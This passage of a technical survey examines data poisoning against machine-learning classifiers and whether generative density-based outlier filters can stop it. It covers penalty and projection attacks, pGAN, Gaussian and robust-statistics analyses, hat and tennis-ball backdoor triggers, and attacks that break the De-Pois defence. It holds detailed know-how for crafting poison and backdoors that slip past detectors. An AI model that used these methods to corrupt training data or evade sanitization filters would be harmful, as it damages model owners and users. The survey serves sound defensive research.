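Here s is the outlier score, and the weight φ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. In the Gaussian example, the attacker's best point lies at a distance of 1/φ from the mean. When φ is 0.1, the distance is 10 and the filter accepts the point, but when φ is 0.05, the distance is 20 and the filter rejects it.

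*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) added such a penalty to an attack on a linear classifier. One version used the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. This penalty jumps whenever a different point becomes the k-th neighbour, and the search often got stuck. A second version, which worked, imposed an infinite penalty beyond a chosen distance from the nearest clean point. On three real data sets, the original attack's points always got the highest outlier score from at least one of four detectors. The modified attack's points mostly did not, even though the penalty imitated only one of the four.

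In their tests on a toy problem with 50 clean points, one unfiltered poisoned point lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a filter in place, the attacker could lower it only to about 94%. If the attacker misjudged the threshold and used a looser distance limit than the defender's, the filter removed the point and the attack had no effect.

The two terms can be hard to balance. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) weighted the damage by α and the risk of detection by 1 − α. The poisoned point was an obvious outlier at α = 1 but already well inside the clean data at α = 0.6, with no intermediate positions, because the detection term had much larger gradients. Dividing each term by an estimate of its largest value made the transition gradual.

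When the resulting attack put most weight on stealth (α = 0.1), most of the defences tested left the model worse off than no defence, because they removed good data and kept the poison. However, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured detectability by how well a clean model predicts the poisoned point's value, rather than by the density of the data, so their results provide little evidence about generative detectors.

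The imbalance would probably be worse with a deep generative model. Moving pixels by a single brightness level raised an ordinary Glow model's average score by about 8,900 bits per image, while a hinge loss is usually a single-digit number. Rescaling does not always solve the problem. If the log-density falls in proportion to distance from the mean, instead of distance squared, the loss grows in proportion to distance too. The search then either stays at the mean or moves away from it without limit, depending on φ, and no value of φ makes it stop at the filter's edge. The attacker can avoid this by penalizing only the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold.

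Fetaya and colleagues used a penalty of that kind in their gradient attack, which did far worse on CIFAR-10 than their boundary attack. The failure of a search that uses such a penalty is therefore weak evidence that a detector is secure.

For text, using a penalty can sometimes let the attacker find the best message exactly. Steinhardt and colleagues suggested a language model as a possible filter, and noted that dynamic programming can often maximize a linear function over a discrete set. A bigram model predicts each word from the previous word alone, so for each position and each possible last word, the attacker only has to store the best message so far. With 5,000 words and 100 positions, this takes about 2.5 billion simple steps, which a computer can do quickly. In a modern language model, every word depends on all the words before it, so this method doesn't work and the attacker has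 to settle for a good message instead of the best one.

### Projecting onto the feasible set

The attacker can move the point back to the nearest accepted one after each step instead of using a penalty, as in the influence attack of Koh and colleagues. The L2 and slab rules have convex feasible sets, so there is exactly one nearest point, and a standard solver finds it. In the Gaussian example, the attacker only has to shrink the point's distance from the mean to 11.15.

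The set that a neural network accepts may be curved, full of holes or in several pieces. For handwritten 7s, it might have one region for 7s with a crossbar and another for 7s without. A point between the two regions could have two nearest neighbours in the set, and a gradient search might find neither.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) used projection to protect a classifier. Before classifying an image x, the defence searches for a code z whose generated image G(z) is as close to x as possible. It rejects x if the closest image it finds is too far away, and otherwise classifies G(z) instead. The search takes thousands of gradient steps and does not find the exact optimum, which unexpectedly helped. The researchers had found pairs of nearly identical generated images that the classifier treated very differently. After projection the difference largely disappeared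 because the search returned slightly different codes, but they did not want to rely on this for security.

An attacker who used the same projection could have the same problem, since the plausible image nearest to a harmful one may be harmless. But the attacker can use any accepted point with a high loss, not just the nearest one. They can follow the gradient of log p(x|y) until the detector accepts the point, check the loss again, and keep the best result from many attempts.

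### Searching the generator's codes

The attacker can also search only among examples that a generative model produces:

maximize over z and y: ℓ(θ; G(z, y), y)

G(z, y) is the example generated from code z for class y. The attacker keeps z within the usual range, which removes the need for a separate penalty or projection. In the Gaussian example, G(z, y) is μ_y + z, and limiting the length of z to 11.15 gives the same worst point as before.

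Ilyas and colleagues ran a similar search for a different purpose. They looked for two codes z and z′ that produce nearly the same image but very different outputs from the classifier C:

maximize ‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖² subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖² ≤ η²

Gradient methods found such pairs using a generator of celebrity faces and a classifier that predicts gender. The search often changed features relevant to gender, and many of the faces were ambiguous even to people. The experiment tested evasion, and nobody trained a model on the faces as poison, but it shows that a search confined to a generator's output can find images that a classifier handles badly.

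The search can fail in several ways. The generator may not produce some of the points that the detector accepts, possibly including the most harmful ones. The defender may also use a different model, which may not classify the generated images as normal. If the generator produces examples that match their labels, the learner's loss on most of them is low, so the search has to find the rare examples near the boundary between classes.

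If all three methods fail, the attacker can generate many candidate points, discard those the detector rejects, and use the remaining point with the highest loss. For CIFAR-10, blends of two photographs would be obvious candidates, since the detector of Fetaya and colleagues readily accepted them.

### Detector errors and plausible poison

Finding poison that the detector accepts does not explain why the detector accepted it. The detector may have scored it wrongly. Glow, for example, gave slightly altered random noise about the same score as real photographs, although no camera would produce such an image. A more accurate density model would reject it. The second premise of the 2018 doubt is about poison that passes because of such errors.

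Other poison is truly typical of the data. The ambiguous faces of Ilyas and colleagues may be an example, and real newsletters that read like advertising would be another. The detector correctly rates such examples as plausible, so a better density model would not remove them. The harm comes from their labels or from how many of them the attacker sends.

In the Gaussian example, the detector uses the exact density but still accepts a point that practically never occurs, because many ordinary points have the same density. This failure fits neither description. Better training would not help, but an additional test along the right direction would. To separate these causes, researchers can use synthetic data with a known density. Poison that passes the learned detector but fails under the true density exploits a model error.

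### What remains valid without convexity

The feasible set of a deep generative model is almost certainly not convex, but the min-max attack does not require convexity. Any point the attacker finds that the detector accepts is a valid poisoning point, and training on it shows damage that an attacker can actually cause, even if a better search would have found a more harmful point.

The defender's guarantee is more fragile, because U(θ) includes the loss on the worst accepted point, and a search that misses this point makes the bound too low. In the Gaussian example with 3% poison, the lowest true value of U(θ) is about 0.345, and with enough data an attacker can push the training loss nearly that high. For the unit-length classifier, the average loss on clean data is 0.083 and the worst accepted loss is 10.15. If the search found only a point with a loss of 6, the defender would compute 0.083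 + 0.03 × 6 = 0.263 and wrongly conclude that no attack could push the training loss higher.

To get a valid bound, the defender has to solve the inner maximization exactly or overestimate it. One way to overestimate is to search a larger set that contains the feasible set and is easier to handle, as Steinhardt and colleagues did when they allowed fractional word counts. The penalty method offers another way. For any φ ≥ 0,

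max over accepted x of (−yθᵀx) ≤ max over all x of [−yθᵀx + φ(log p(x|y) + τ_y)]

because the term multiplied by φ is never negative for an accepted point. With a bigram model, dynamic programming can compute the right-hand side exactly, so a defender could certify such a filter. For a deep network, the defender would need a proven limit on the density over the entire input space. That is much harder than proving a limit near one image, and the result would probably be too loose to be useful.

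The theorem that two distinct poisoned points are enough also depends on convexity, so the attacker might need more than two. This may not matter much on CIFAR-10, where blends usually pass.

### The closest existing attack

No published experiment appears to have tested the full combination, in which a min-max attack searches the feasible set of a generative detector and the defender then filters the poison with that detector. The closest is pGAN, an attack that Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, built from three networks. A generator G produces poisoned examples for a chosen label. A discriminator D tries to tell them from genuine examples with that label. A classifier C, which stands in for the victim's model, trains on a mixture of the two. The objective is

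min over G, max over D and C: α V(D, G) + (1 − α) W(C, G)

V is the usual GAN objective, which is high when the discriminator can spot the poison. W is the negative of the classifier's training loss:

W = −[λ · (average loss on poison) + (1 − λ) · (average loss on clean data)]

Here λ is the share of poison in the mixture. The classifier maximizes W by fitting its training data, while the generator minimizes W by producing poison that the classifier fits badly. This is close to the original min-max attack, except that a generator replaces the search for the worst point, a discriminator replaces the filter, and there are no decoy parameters.

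The parameter α sets the balance between stealth and damage. At α = 1, pGAN is an ordinary GAN that imitates the chosen class. At α = 0, it ignores detection. On two overlapping Gaussian classes in two dimensions, lowering α from 1 moved the poison towards the region where the classes overlap, and setting it to 0 moved the poison far from both classes. On this simple problem with a linear classifier, the poison did a lot of damage at α = 0 but very little at any α above 0.

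The main experiments used neural networks to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST, and sneakers from ankle boots in FashionMNIST. The poisoned examples were labeled "5" or "ankle boot" and replaced genuine examples of that class. With α = 0.1, the most aggressive setting in this test, the error on MNIST rose from 2.5% to just over 12% when 40% of the training set was poisoned. On FashionMNIST, the error started at 4.75% and rose by less. Higher values of α raised the error less. The 40% share is far larger than the 3% used in the attacks on Enron.

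Smaller amounts of poison still considerably reduced the model's accuracy on a single class. In a test with all ten digits, replacing 4% of the training set raised the share of 3s that the model classified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%. The overall error barely changed, so a defender who monitored only that would probably not notice the attack.

In these experiments, Muñoz-González and colleagues used the non-generative defence of Paudice and colleagues, which scores an example by its distance to its five nearest neighbours among 20 trusted examples. They fitted one detector per class on 500 trusted examples and set each to keep 95% of genuine data. For every α of 0.1 or more, the detectors rejected a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine examples. The generator had avoided the sparse outskirts of the class, where unusual but genuine examples lie.

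Much of this poison might pass a density model too, for the same reason. Some poisoned "ankle boots" looked like high-top sneakers or low-cut boots, and the researchers found some of the genuine images just as hard to classify. But they point out that pGAN's discriminator should always do better than chance, because the poison has to differ from the clean data to cause harm. A strong generative detector might pick up the same differences, but it would lack the discriminator's main advantage of training on examples known to be poison.

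Training pGAN involves the same balancing problem as the penalty method. With a small λ, poison has little effect on the classifier, so the generator receives only a weak training signal for causing damage and learns mainly to produce normal-looking points. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore trained with a large share of poison even when they planned to use little. They also found that the attack weakened as the victim's training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with the poisoned share fixed at 20%.

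### Refitting the detector on poisoned data

Many defenders have no trusted examples and must fit the detector to the data they want to filter. Training a generative model usually means maximizing the average log-likelihood of its training set, so 300 copies of a poisoned point count as much as 300 clean examples. Giving that point a high density can therefore raise the average.

A Gaussian detector that estimates its own covariance shows how far this can go. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean examples in 100 dimensions, and the attacker adds 300 copies of one point at a distance r from the mean. The copies stretch the estimated covariance in their direction. If f = 300/5,300 is their share of the class, their squared distance from the new mean, relative to the new spread, is

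(1 − f) r² / (1 + f r²)

At r = 11.15, the edge of the feasible set, the point's score falls from 124.3 to 14.6. Typical clean points score about 100, so the poison now looks more normal than practically all of them. As r increases, the score approaches 5,000/300 = 16.7 but never exceeds it, so the filter would accept the copies at any distance. A little over 40 copies would be enough for the filter to do so.

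The L2 rule avoids this weakness because it estimates only the mean, which a small cluster barely moves. The SVD rule is vulnerable because clustered poison can add its own direction to the few that the rule treats as normal. An autoencoder without nonlinear layers learns the same directions, so it would also reconstruct such poison well.

Deep generative models are far more flexible than a Gaussian, but how much they favour a poisoned cluster depends on how long they train and how much they memorize. Glow scored its CIFAR-10 training images only slightly better than unseen ones. Repeated or nearly identical images would probably get a larger advantage, because the model trains on them more often.

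Refitting the filter can also hinder the attacker, since it changes the set they have to search. Koh and colleagues handle this by repeatedly finding poison for the current filter and then refitting the filter with that poison included. This makes progress as long as the refitted filter still accepts the poison. With the L2 and slab rules, the alternation matters mainly when there is a lot of poison. At 30% poison on MNIST-1-7, the influence attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points without refitting and by 7.5 with it.

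Refitting a generative detector means training another network, and two training runs on the same data can put the edge of the feasible set in different places. An attacker would have to place poisoned points well inside the edge, where they can do less harm. Clustering the points reduces this problem, because refitting then tends to move the edge in the attacker's favour.

Two studies show that generative models are easy to poison, although neither tested an outlier detector. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) targets diffusion models that protect a classifier. In one experiment, the attacker poisoned only the CIFAR-10 data that the victim used to fine-tune a clean diffusion model. With 0.3% poison, the attack succeeded on 41.5% of inputs carrying the attacker's trigger pattern, and with 2% it succeeded on 79.1%. Accuracy on clean images stayed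 at about 89%, so the damage was not obvious.

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, planted false associations between pairs of features. The attacker takes one example that has only feature A and another that has only feature B, and changes them so that one has both features and the other has neither. Each feature remains exactly as common as before, but the two now occur together more often. A GAN and a diffusion model trained on such data learned the false association, and their image quality stayed about the same. A detector that learned it too would presumably rate examples with both features as more normal than it should. A defender who checked only each feature's frequency or the quality of generated samples would not see the change.

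Fitting the detector on trusted data avoids these problems, but a generative model needs a lot of data. Koh and colleagues observe that a defender with a large trusted data set could train the classifier on it directly, with no need for filtering. A generative filter is therefore most useful when trusted examples are plentiful but unlabelled. Without labels, it can model p(x) but not p(x|y), so it cannot detect wrong labels.

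## What a perfect density model can and cannot prevent

Better training would remove many of a detector's errors, but the first premise of the 2018 doubt is that even an exact model of the data leaves room for attacks. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* gives the example of a multivariate Gaussian, where a perfect generative model cannot stop an attacker from substantially skewing "empirical statistics of the data". The simplest such statistic is the mean, and for a Gaussian the damage is easy to calculate. It depends heavily on whether the defender judges points one at a time or the data set as a whole.

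### Poison in the shell

Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions, and the defender wants to estimate their mean from 10,000 clean points. A typical point lies about 10 units from the mean, and 95% of points lie between 8.6 and 11.4 units away, so the data form a thin shell.

The attacker adds 300 points, all 10 units from the mean in the same direction. The exact density depends only on the distance from the mean, so each poisoned point scores the same as a typical clean one and the filter accepts all 300. They move the average by

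(300 / 10,300) × 10 ≈ 0.29

Without poison, the average of 10,000 points would miss the true mean by a sampling error of about √(d/n) = √(100/10,000) = 0.1, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of points. In 10,000 dimensions, the shell lies at a distance of 100, so the same share of poison moves the average by 2.9, while the sampling error is 1. Collecting more data reduces the sampling error but not the shift. With a million clean points and 30,000 poisoned ones in 100 dimensions, the sampling error would be 0.01, but the shift would still be 0.29.

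A stricter filter of the same kind would not help. As *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* explains, any point in the shell is as likely to occur as any other, so the defender cannot discard one without risking the loss of clean data. Every clean point is also about 10 units from the center in its own direction. The poison differs only in that 300 points share a direction. The slab rule could catch such points in the earlier classification example because the defender knew which direction mattered, but here the defender does not.

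Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a general version of this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. For any score computed from a single example, even one that uses the exact density, there are other distributions that produce exactly the same scores as the clean data, unless the score practically identifies the example. Against those distributions, the test does no better than guessing. For example, every roll of a fair die has a likelihood of 1/6, so a loaded die that always lands on six would pass a likelihood test on every roll.

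The shell attack works like the loaded die. If the attacker also copies the natural spread of distances while keeping the direction fixed, the poisoned points have exactly the same distribution of scores as clean points. A filter that discards 5% of clean points would then catch about 15 of the 300 poisoned points.

A less accurate model can be a better filter. If clean data have density p and the attacker draws poison from a density q, the best possible score is the ratio p/q. Zhang and colleagues point out that a "wrong" model proportional to this ratio would detect the poison better than the exact density. The defender would have to know q to build such a model, and an attacker can change q in response.

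### Why medians don't solve the problem

In one dimension, the standard protection against outliers is the median instead of the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the obvious extension to higher dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately, can still have an error that grows as ε√d.

The coordinate-wise median can do worse than the mean in the example. If the attacker places all 300 points at (1, 1, …, 1), which is 10 units from the true mean, each coordinate's median moves by about 0.038. Over 100 coordinates, this gives a total shift of 0.038 × √100 = 0.38, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary average. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also be off by an amount proportional to ε√d.

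Tukey's median is a better generalization. It finds a centre that is close to the median in every direction, not just along the coordinate axes, and its error for Gaussian data does not grow with the dimension. But computing it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in high dimensions.

### Testing the whole data set

Poison that moves the mean also increases the variance. If a share ε of the points moves the average by δ in some direction, those points must lie about δ/ε away in that direction on average, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance along it. In 100 dimensions, with f = 300/10,300, the variance along the poison's direction becomes

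(1 − f) + f(1 − f) × 10² ≈ 3.8

In a clean sample of 10,000 points, the variance in the most variable direction is only about (1 + √(d/n))² = 1.21. The defender can find the most variable direction quickly by computing the top eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix.

Spectral filtering turns this into an algorithm:

1. Remove points that are absurdly far away, for example more than 10√d from the coordinate-wise median.
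2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points, and find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is no larger than clean data would produce, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, remove points that are too far out, and return to step 2.

In the example, one pass is enough. Along the suspicious direction, the poisoned points lie 9.7 units from the average, and a clean sample of this size would rarely contain a point beyond 4.5. In harder cases, step 4 also removes clean points. One version removes points at random from the fraction ε that lie furthest out along the suspicious direction, with probabilities that rise with the squared distance along it. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* proves that this removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones on average, and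 that the final estimate is accurate with probability at least two thirds.

An attacker who knows about the test can keep the variance under 1.21 by moving the poison closer. The 300 points can then lie at most 2.9 units out in the shared direction, but the attacker can still keep each one at a typical distance by spreading them in other directions. The poison then moves the mean by about 0.085, which is less than the sampling error. The attacker could raise this shift to about 0.11 by choosing the direction in which the clean sample happens to vary least.

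The table compares the two cases, with 10,000 clean and 300 poisoned points in each.

| | 100 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from the mean | 10 | 100 |
| Sampling error without poison | 0.1 | 1 |
| Shift when the defender filters by density | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| Largest variance in a clean sample | 1.21 | 4 |
| Variance along the poison's direction | 3.8 | 284 |
| Shift if the attacker stays under the variance limit | 0.085 | 0.30 |

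Spectral filtering misses some poisoned points, but it doesn't need to find them all. If the attacker put the 300 points in random directions around the shell, the defender could not tell them from clean data, but the poisoned points would mostly cancel out and move the mean by only about 0.017.

Not every set-level test works, however. The shell poison has exactly the expected score, so it would pass the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues at any batch size, just as a thousand rolls of the loaded die have the same average likelihood as a thousand rolls of a fair one. Detecting the loaded die requires counting how often each face comes up.

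### How accurate an estimate can be

Even an ideal defender with unlimited data cannot eliminate the error. Diakonikolas and Kane give the argument for Gaussians. If two Gaussians have slightly different means, the attacker can add poison to each so that the two mixtures are identical, and then no procedure can determine which mean is true. With 300 poisoned points for every 10,000 clean ones, this works for means up to about 0.075 apart, so the defender's estimate must be off by at least about 0.038 in one of the two cases.

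An attacker can cause more error when the defender knows less about the clean data. Two distributions can differ only in their rare extreme values and still have quite different means. The table gives the best achievable error under several assumptions, with a numerical value for ε = 0.03 that leaves out constant factors.

| Assumption about the clean data | Best achievable error | At ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
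| Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.03 |
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.06 |
| Bounded fourth moments, variance 1 in every direction | ε^(3/4) | 0.07 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.17σ |

None of these errors grows with the dimension, whereas the shell attack on an ordinary average causes an error of ε√d. Fast algorithms achieve the last three. For the Gaussian case, the fast algorithms in the textbook chapter reach ε√log(1/ε), while a simple method that achieves ε takes time proportional to 2^d, which is impractical in 100 dimensions. The guarantees hold even if the attacker can replace clean points as well as add new ones, but the sampling error falls to ε only when n is about d/ε². That is roughly 110,000 points in the 100-dimensional example, so with 10,000 points the sampling error is larger than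 the error from a well-hidden attack.

The proofs in the textbook chapter require the clean data to be stable, meaning that removing any share ε of the points changes the mean by at most δ and the variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε. Steinhardt's 2018 thesis uses a weaker condition called resilience, which limits only the change in the mean. Resilience makes accurate estimation possible in principle, because the defender could search for any large resilient subset of the data. Such a subset must share most of its points with the clean data, so its mean must be close to the clean mean. But trying all subsets would take far too long, and researchers believe that no fast algorithm can match this accuracy from resilience alone. The fast algorithms in the thesis need bounded moments.

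Spectral filtering also depends on knowing how much clean data should vary. If the defender knew only that the variance was at most 4 in every direction, the shell poison would pass with a variance of 3.8. With an exact density model, the defender can calculate the expected covariance.

A defender with an exact model could also read the true mean directly from it, without using the suspect data. The Gaussian example is therefore unrealistic, but it shows in isolation how scoring points separately discards information that even a perfect model contains.

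### From a mean to a classifier

Few attackers care about the mean itself, so the argument must connect it to classification errors. The simplest classifier assigns each point to the class with the nearer mean. Suppose the two class means are 4 units apart, each class has 10,000 clean points, and the attacker adds 300 points to each. The attacker places the poison for one class in the shell, in a direction unrelated to the classes, and the poison for the other in the opposite direction.

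In 100 dimensions, this raises the test error only from 2.3% to 2.4%. In 10,000 dimensions, the error rises from about 3% to 13%. If the attacker has to stay under the variance limit in each class, the error stays at about 3%. A shift in the mean can therefore be large compared with the sampling error and still do little harm, unless it is also large compared with the distance between the classes.

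Classifiers trained by minimizing a loss are also sensitive to averages, because each training step follows the average gradient over the data. With the hinge loss, the exact density filter leaves an attacker much more room even in 100 dimensions, as the earlier example showed. Sever adapts the same remedy by applying spectral filtering to the gradients instead of the data points. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* calls Sever's early results promising but recommends testing it with direct attacks. Sever later did little against the attack of Lu and colleagues. Gradients change throughout training and nobody knows their clean covariance exactly, so the guarantees for means do not transfer automatically. Theorists have proved guarantees for some classifiers, but only under strong assumptions about the data, such as a log-concave density.

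How much harm gets past a filter also depends on the loss function. Suppose the learner could minimize the number of training errors. The best classifier for the clean data misclassifies at most all 300 poisoned points, so the learner's classifier would make at most 300 more errors in total than that one makes on the clean data. With 10,000 clean points, the attacker could add at most 3 percentage points of error on the clean training data, even without a filter. On Enron, the same fraction of poison added about 21 points of test error to an SVM. The difference arises because the hinge loss has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified point can count as much as ten ordinary errors. But minimizing the number of errors is computationally hard in general. A bounded loss that approximates the error count would no longer be convex, which might let an attacker steer training into a bad local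 minimum.

Some data sets allow an attacker to do little damage even without a density model. Steinhardt and colleagues certified two image data sets using only distance rules based on the true class centroids. The Gaussian example suggests why. If the class means lay more than about 12.2 units from the boundary instead of 2, no point that the density filter accepted would have any hinge loss under the correct classifier. The first premise is therefore true of some distributions and false of others, depending largely on the distance between the classes relative to the width of the feasible set.

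### When the data are not Gaussian

An exact density might be more useful for photographs than for Gaussians. A Gaussian has some density at every point, but Zhang and colleagues argue that CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, does not overlap with the house numbers at all, so its true density at any house number is zero. On this view, the failures described earlier come entirely from errors in the models, and a perfect model would separate the two data sets without error.

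This is a good argument about accidental outliers, but a poisoner can choose points inside the region where real data occur. Zhang and colleagues also proved that if the outliers overlap with the clean data, any test that examines one example at a time will make errors. No one knows how far an attacker could move the average of real photographs by using only photographs that could occur, because no one has the true density.

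Even a true density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Suppose the gaps between one sender's messages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 minutes. The density at 1 minute is about 147 times the density at 500 minutes, so the longer gap looks stranger. If the defender records the logarithm of each gap instead, the density is equally exact, but it is 3.4 times higher at 500 minutes than at 1 minute, so the shorter gap looks stranger.

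Stretching a region of space lowers its density and compressing it raises the density, as happens in a normalizing flow. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a sound detector should classify a point the same way before and after such a change of coordinates, since both sets of coordinates contain the same information. For continuous data with a positive density throughout a convex region, they prove two results about how badly density fails this standard.

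The first result is that for almost any ranking of the points from normal to strange, there are coordinates in which the exact density gives that ranking. More precisely, the density in the new coordinates can equal any continuous function that stays above some positive number, and the conversion needs to change only one coordinate. In other coordinates, the data are spread evenly over a cube, so every point has the same density and passes a typicality test.

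The second result covers defenders who standardize their data to a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian, as normalizing flows do. In two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. Standardizing the data therefore does not determine which points are outliers.

An example with coloured pixels shows that the problem can arise in ordinary coordinates. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colours with a side of 10 brightness levels. White pixels are about a thousand times rarer, but they fall in a cube with a side of one level, which has a thousandth of the volume, so the two densities are equal. A person would see the white pixels as obvious outliers, but a detector with the exact density flags only a few pixels of a particular dark grey.

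These theorems show that an exact density does not by itself determine which points to reject, so a defender who uses raw pixel values has chosen coordinates that may not suit the task. The theorems do not give a poisoner a new attack, because the defender chooses the coordinates and an attacker who can only add points has to work within the resulting feasible set.

Le Lan and Dinh recommend scoring points by the ratio of two densities, because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. The label score log p(x|y) − log p(x) is the log of such a ratio, and so is the likelihood ratio score of Ren and colleagues. The defender must then choose the second density, which amounts to guessing what outliers look like.

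The proofs do not cover discrete data such as text. Renaming the possible messages does not change their probabilities, so a language model's score is safe from this problem. But deciding what counts as the same message involves a similar choice, for example when a model splits text into tokens or treats different forms of a word as one.

The two papers also disagree about whether the house numbers overlap with the other data set. Zhang and colleagues assume they don't, while Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere and note that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would make the two data sets overlap. With slight noise, the density at a clear picture of a house number would still be extremely low, so in practice an exact model in pixel coordinates would probably still reject it. The choice of coordinates matters more for borderline examples, which a careful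 poisoner would use.

### Backdoors that look like natural features

Some poison may be impossible to separate from real data, even in principle. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue this about backdoor attacks, in which the attacker teaches a model to respond to a trigger, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small red square to some training images and labels them "dog". The trained model then classifies any image with a red square as a dog. Unlike an indiscriminate attack, a backdoor attack is meant to leave accuracy on ordinary images unchanged.

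Khaddaj and colleagues used hats instead of an artificial trigger. They pasted them onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these data tended to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared in another picture. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, and the labels are correct. Another of their examples required no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", because it learned that association from the original data. Another group found that adding antlers similarly makes CIFAR-10 models tend to answer "deer".

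They conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They support this with examples rather than a proof, but the examples show that the task is badly defined, since there is no clear reason why a detector should flag the hats and ignore the tennis balls.

Every defence therefore needs an assumption, and attackers can try to violate it. Spectral filters rely on the common assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in a network's internal features. Khaddaj and colleagues tested one such filter, Spectral Signatures, against eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with between 1.5% and 10% poison. It restored accuracy on images with the trigger to more than 82% in three cases and to between 72% and 78% in two. In the other three, accuracy stayed at 31% or less. SPECTRE, which also estimates the covariance of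 the clean features, exceeded 80% against only one of the six attacks for which they report its results. These standard attacks were not designed to evade the filters, so set-level tests are much less reliable on real images than the Gaussian theory might suggest.

Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. If an attack violated this assumption, some natural feature would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's trigger.

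To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data and fitted a linear formula that predicts each model's output from the examples it trained on. They proved that if the formula is accurate and the trigger is stronger than every other equally common feature by enough, the poisoned examples are the unique solution of an optimization problem. Solving that problem exactly is too slow, so they used an approximate search, which the proof does not cover. It still worked well. After they removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one case), accuracy on images with the trigger was 83% to 85% for all eight attacks, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

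The assumption failed at first for one attack with 5% poison. A random half of the data already contained so many triggers that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem.

An exact model of natural images would not detect the hats in individual pictures if the attacker added them realistically. It could reveal that the training set contained too many cats in hats, because it would include how common they should be. Khaddaj and colleagues note that researchers have almost no formal description of how image data sets are distributed, so their argument applies to current defenders. For the tennis ball, even an exact model would not detect a problem, because the training data are distributed as they should be.

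## Generative filters proposed for poisoned data, and their results

A defence that an ideal attacker could beat may still stop most real attacks. Since 2021, several groups have built generative defences against poisoned training data and tested them on published attacks, often with very good results. The attackers in these tests usually knew nothing about the defence. The results therefore show how well the defences handle existing poison, but are much weaker evidence of how well they would handle poison designed to pass them.

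### De-Pois

*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) aims to filter out any type of poisoning. The defender needs trusted examples, by default 20% of the training data, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. The method has three steps.

1. A GAN that receives the label as an extra input learns from the trusted examples and generates more, until there are about as many as in the original training set. A separate classifier checks whether the generated examples match their labels, and its loss feeds back into the GAN's training.
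2. A second GAN trains on the enlarged set. Its discriminator, the critic, learns to give higher scores to examples that look real for their label.
3. The filter computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the critic's scores on the enlarged set, and discards every training example that scores below μ − 1.96σ.

If the scores follow a bell curve, this threshold removes about 2.5% of the clean data. Because the critic takes the label as input, it can also detect mislabeled examples.

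Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois with 20 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. It sorted 92.9% of examples correctly when the attacker flipped labels in a small data set with two features, and 83.8% when the attacker poisoned a data set of house prices. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86.9% for a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels and differ only slightly from real ones. Its accuracy was lowest, at 78.3%, for pGAN, which trains its poison against a discriminator.

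These figures are less impressive than they look, because a filter that accepted everything would sort 83.3% of such a mixture correctly. For the house prices, an accuracy of 83.8% means about 19.4 errors per 120 examples. The reported recall of 0.980 appears to be the share of clean examples that the filter kept, because the published scores are consistent with each other only under that definition. If so, De-Pois discarded 2 clean examples and accepted 17.4 of the 20 poisoned ones, which means it caught about 13% of the poison. By the same calculation, it would have caught about half of the poison in the clean-label attack and 80% in the flipped-label attack. The pGAN scores do not fit this pattern, so it is unclear how much of that poison De-Pois caught.

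The filter also depends on its trusted data. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 70% as the trusted share shrank from 5% to 0.5%.

Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022), in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, attacked the filter with knowledge of its design. They altered MNIST digits with one gradient step against the critic, then one against the classifier. The critic flagged about 21% of these images, compared with 35% when they attacked only the classifier. Attackers who could see only the two networks' outputs did almost as well by training copies of both and attacking the copies. The changes to the digits were large, but a poisoner doesn't need to keep the images close to the originals.

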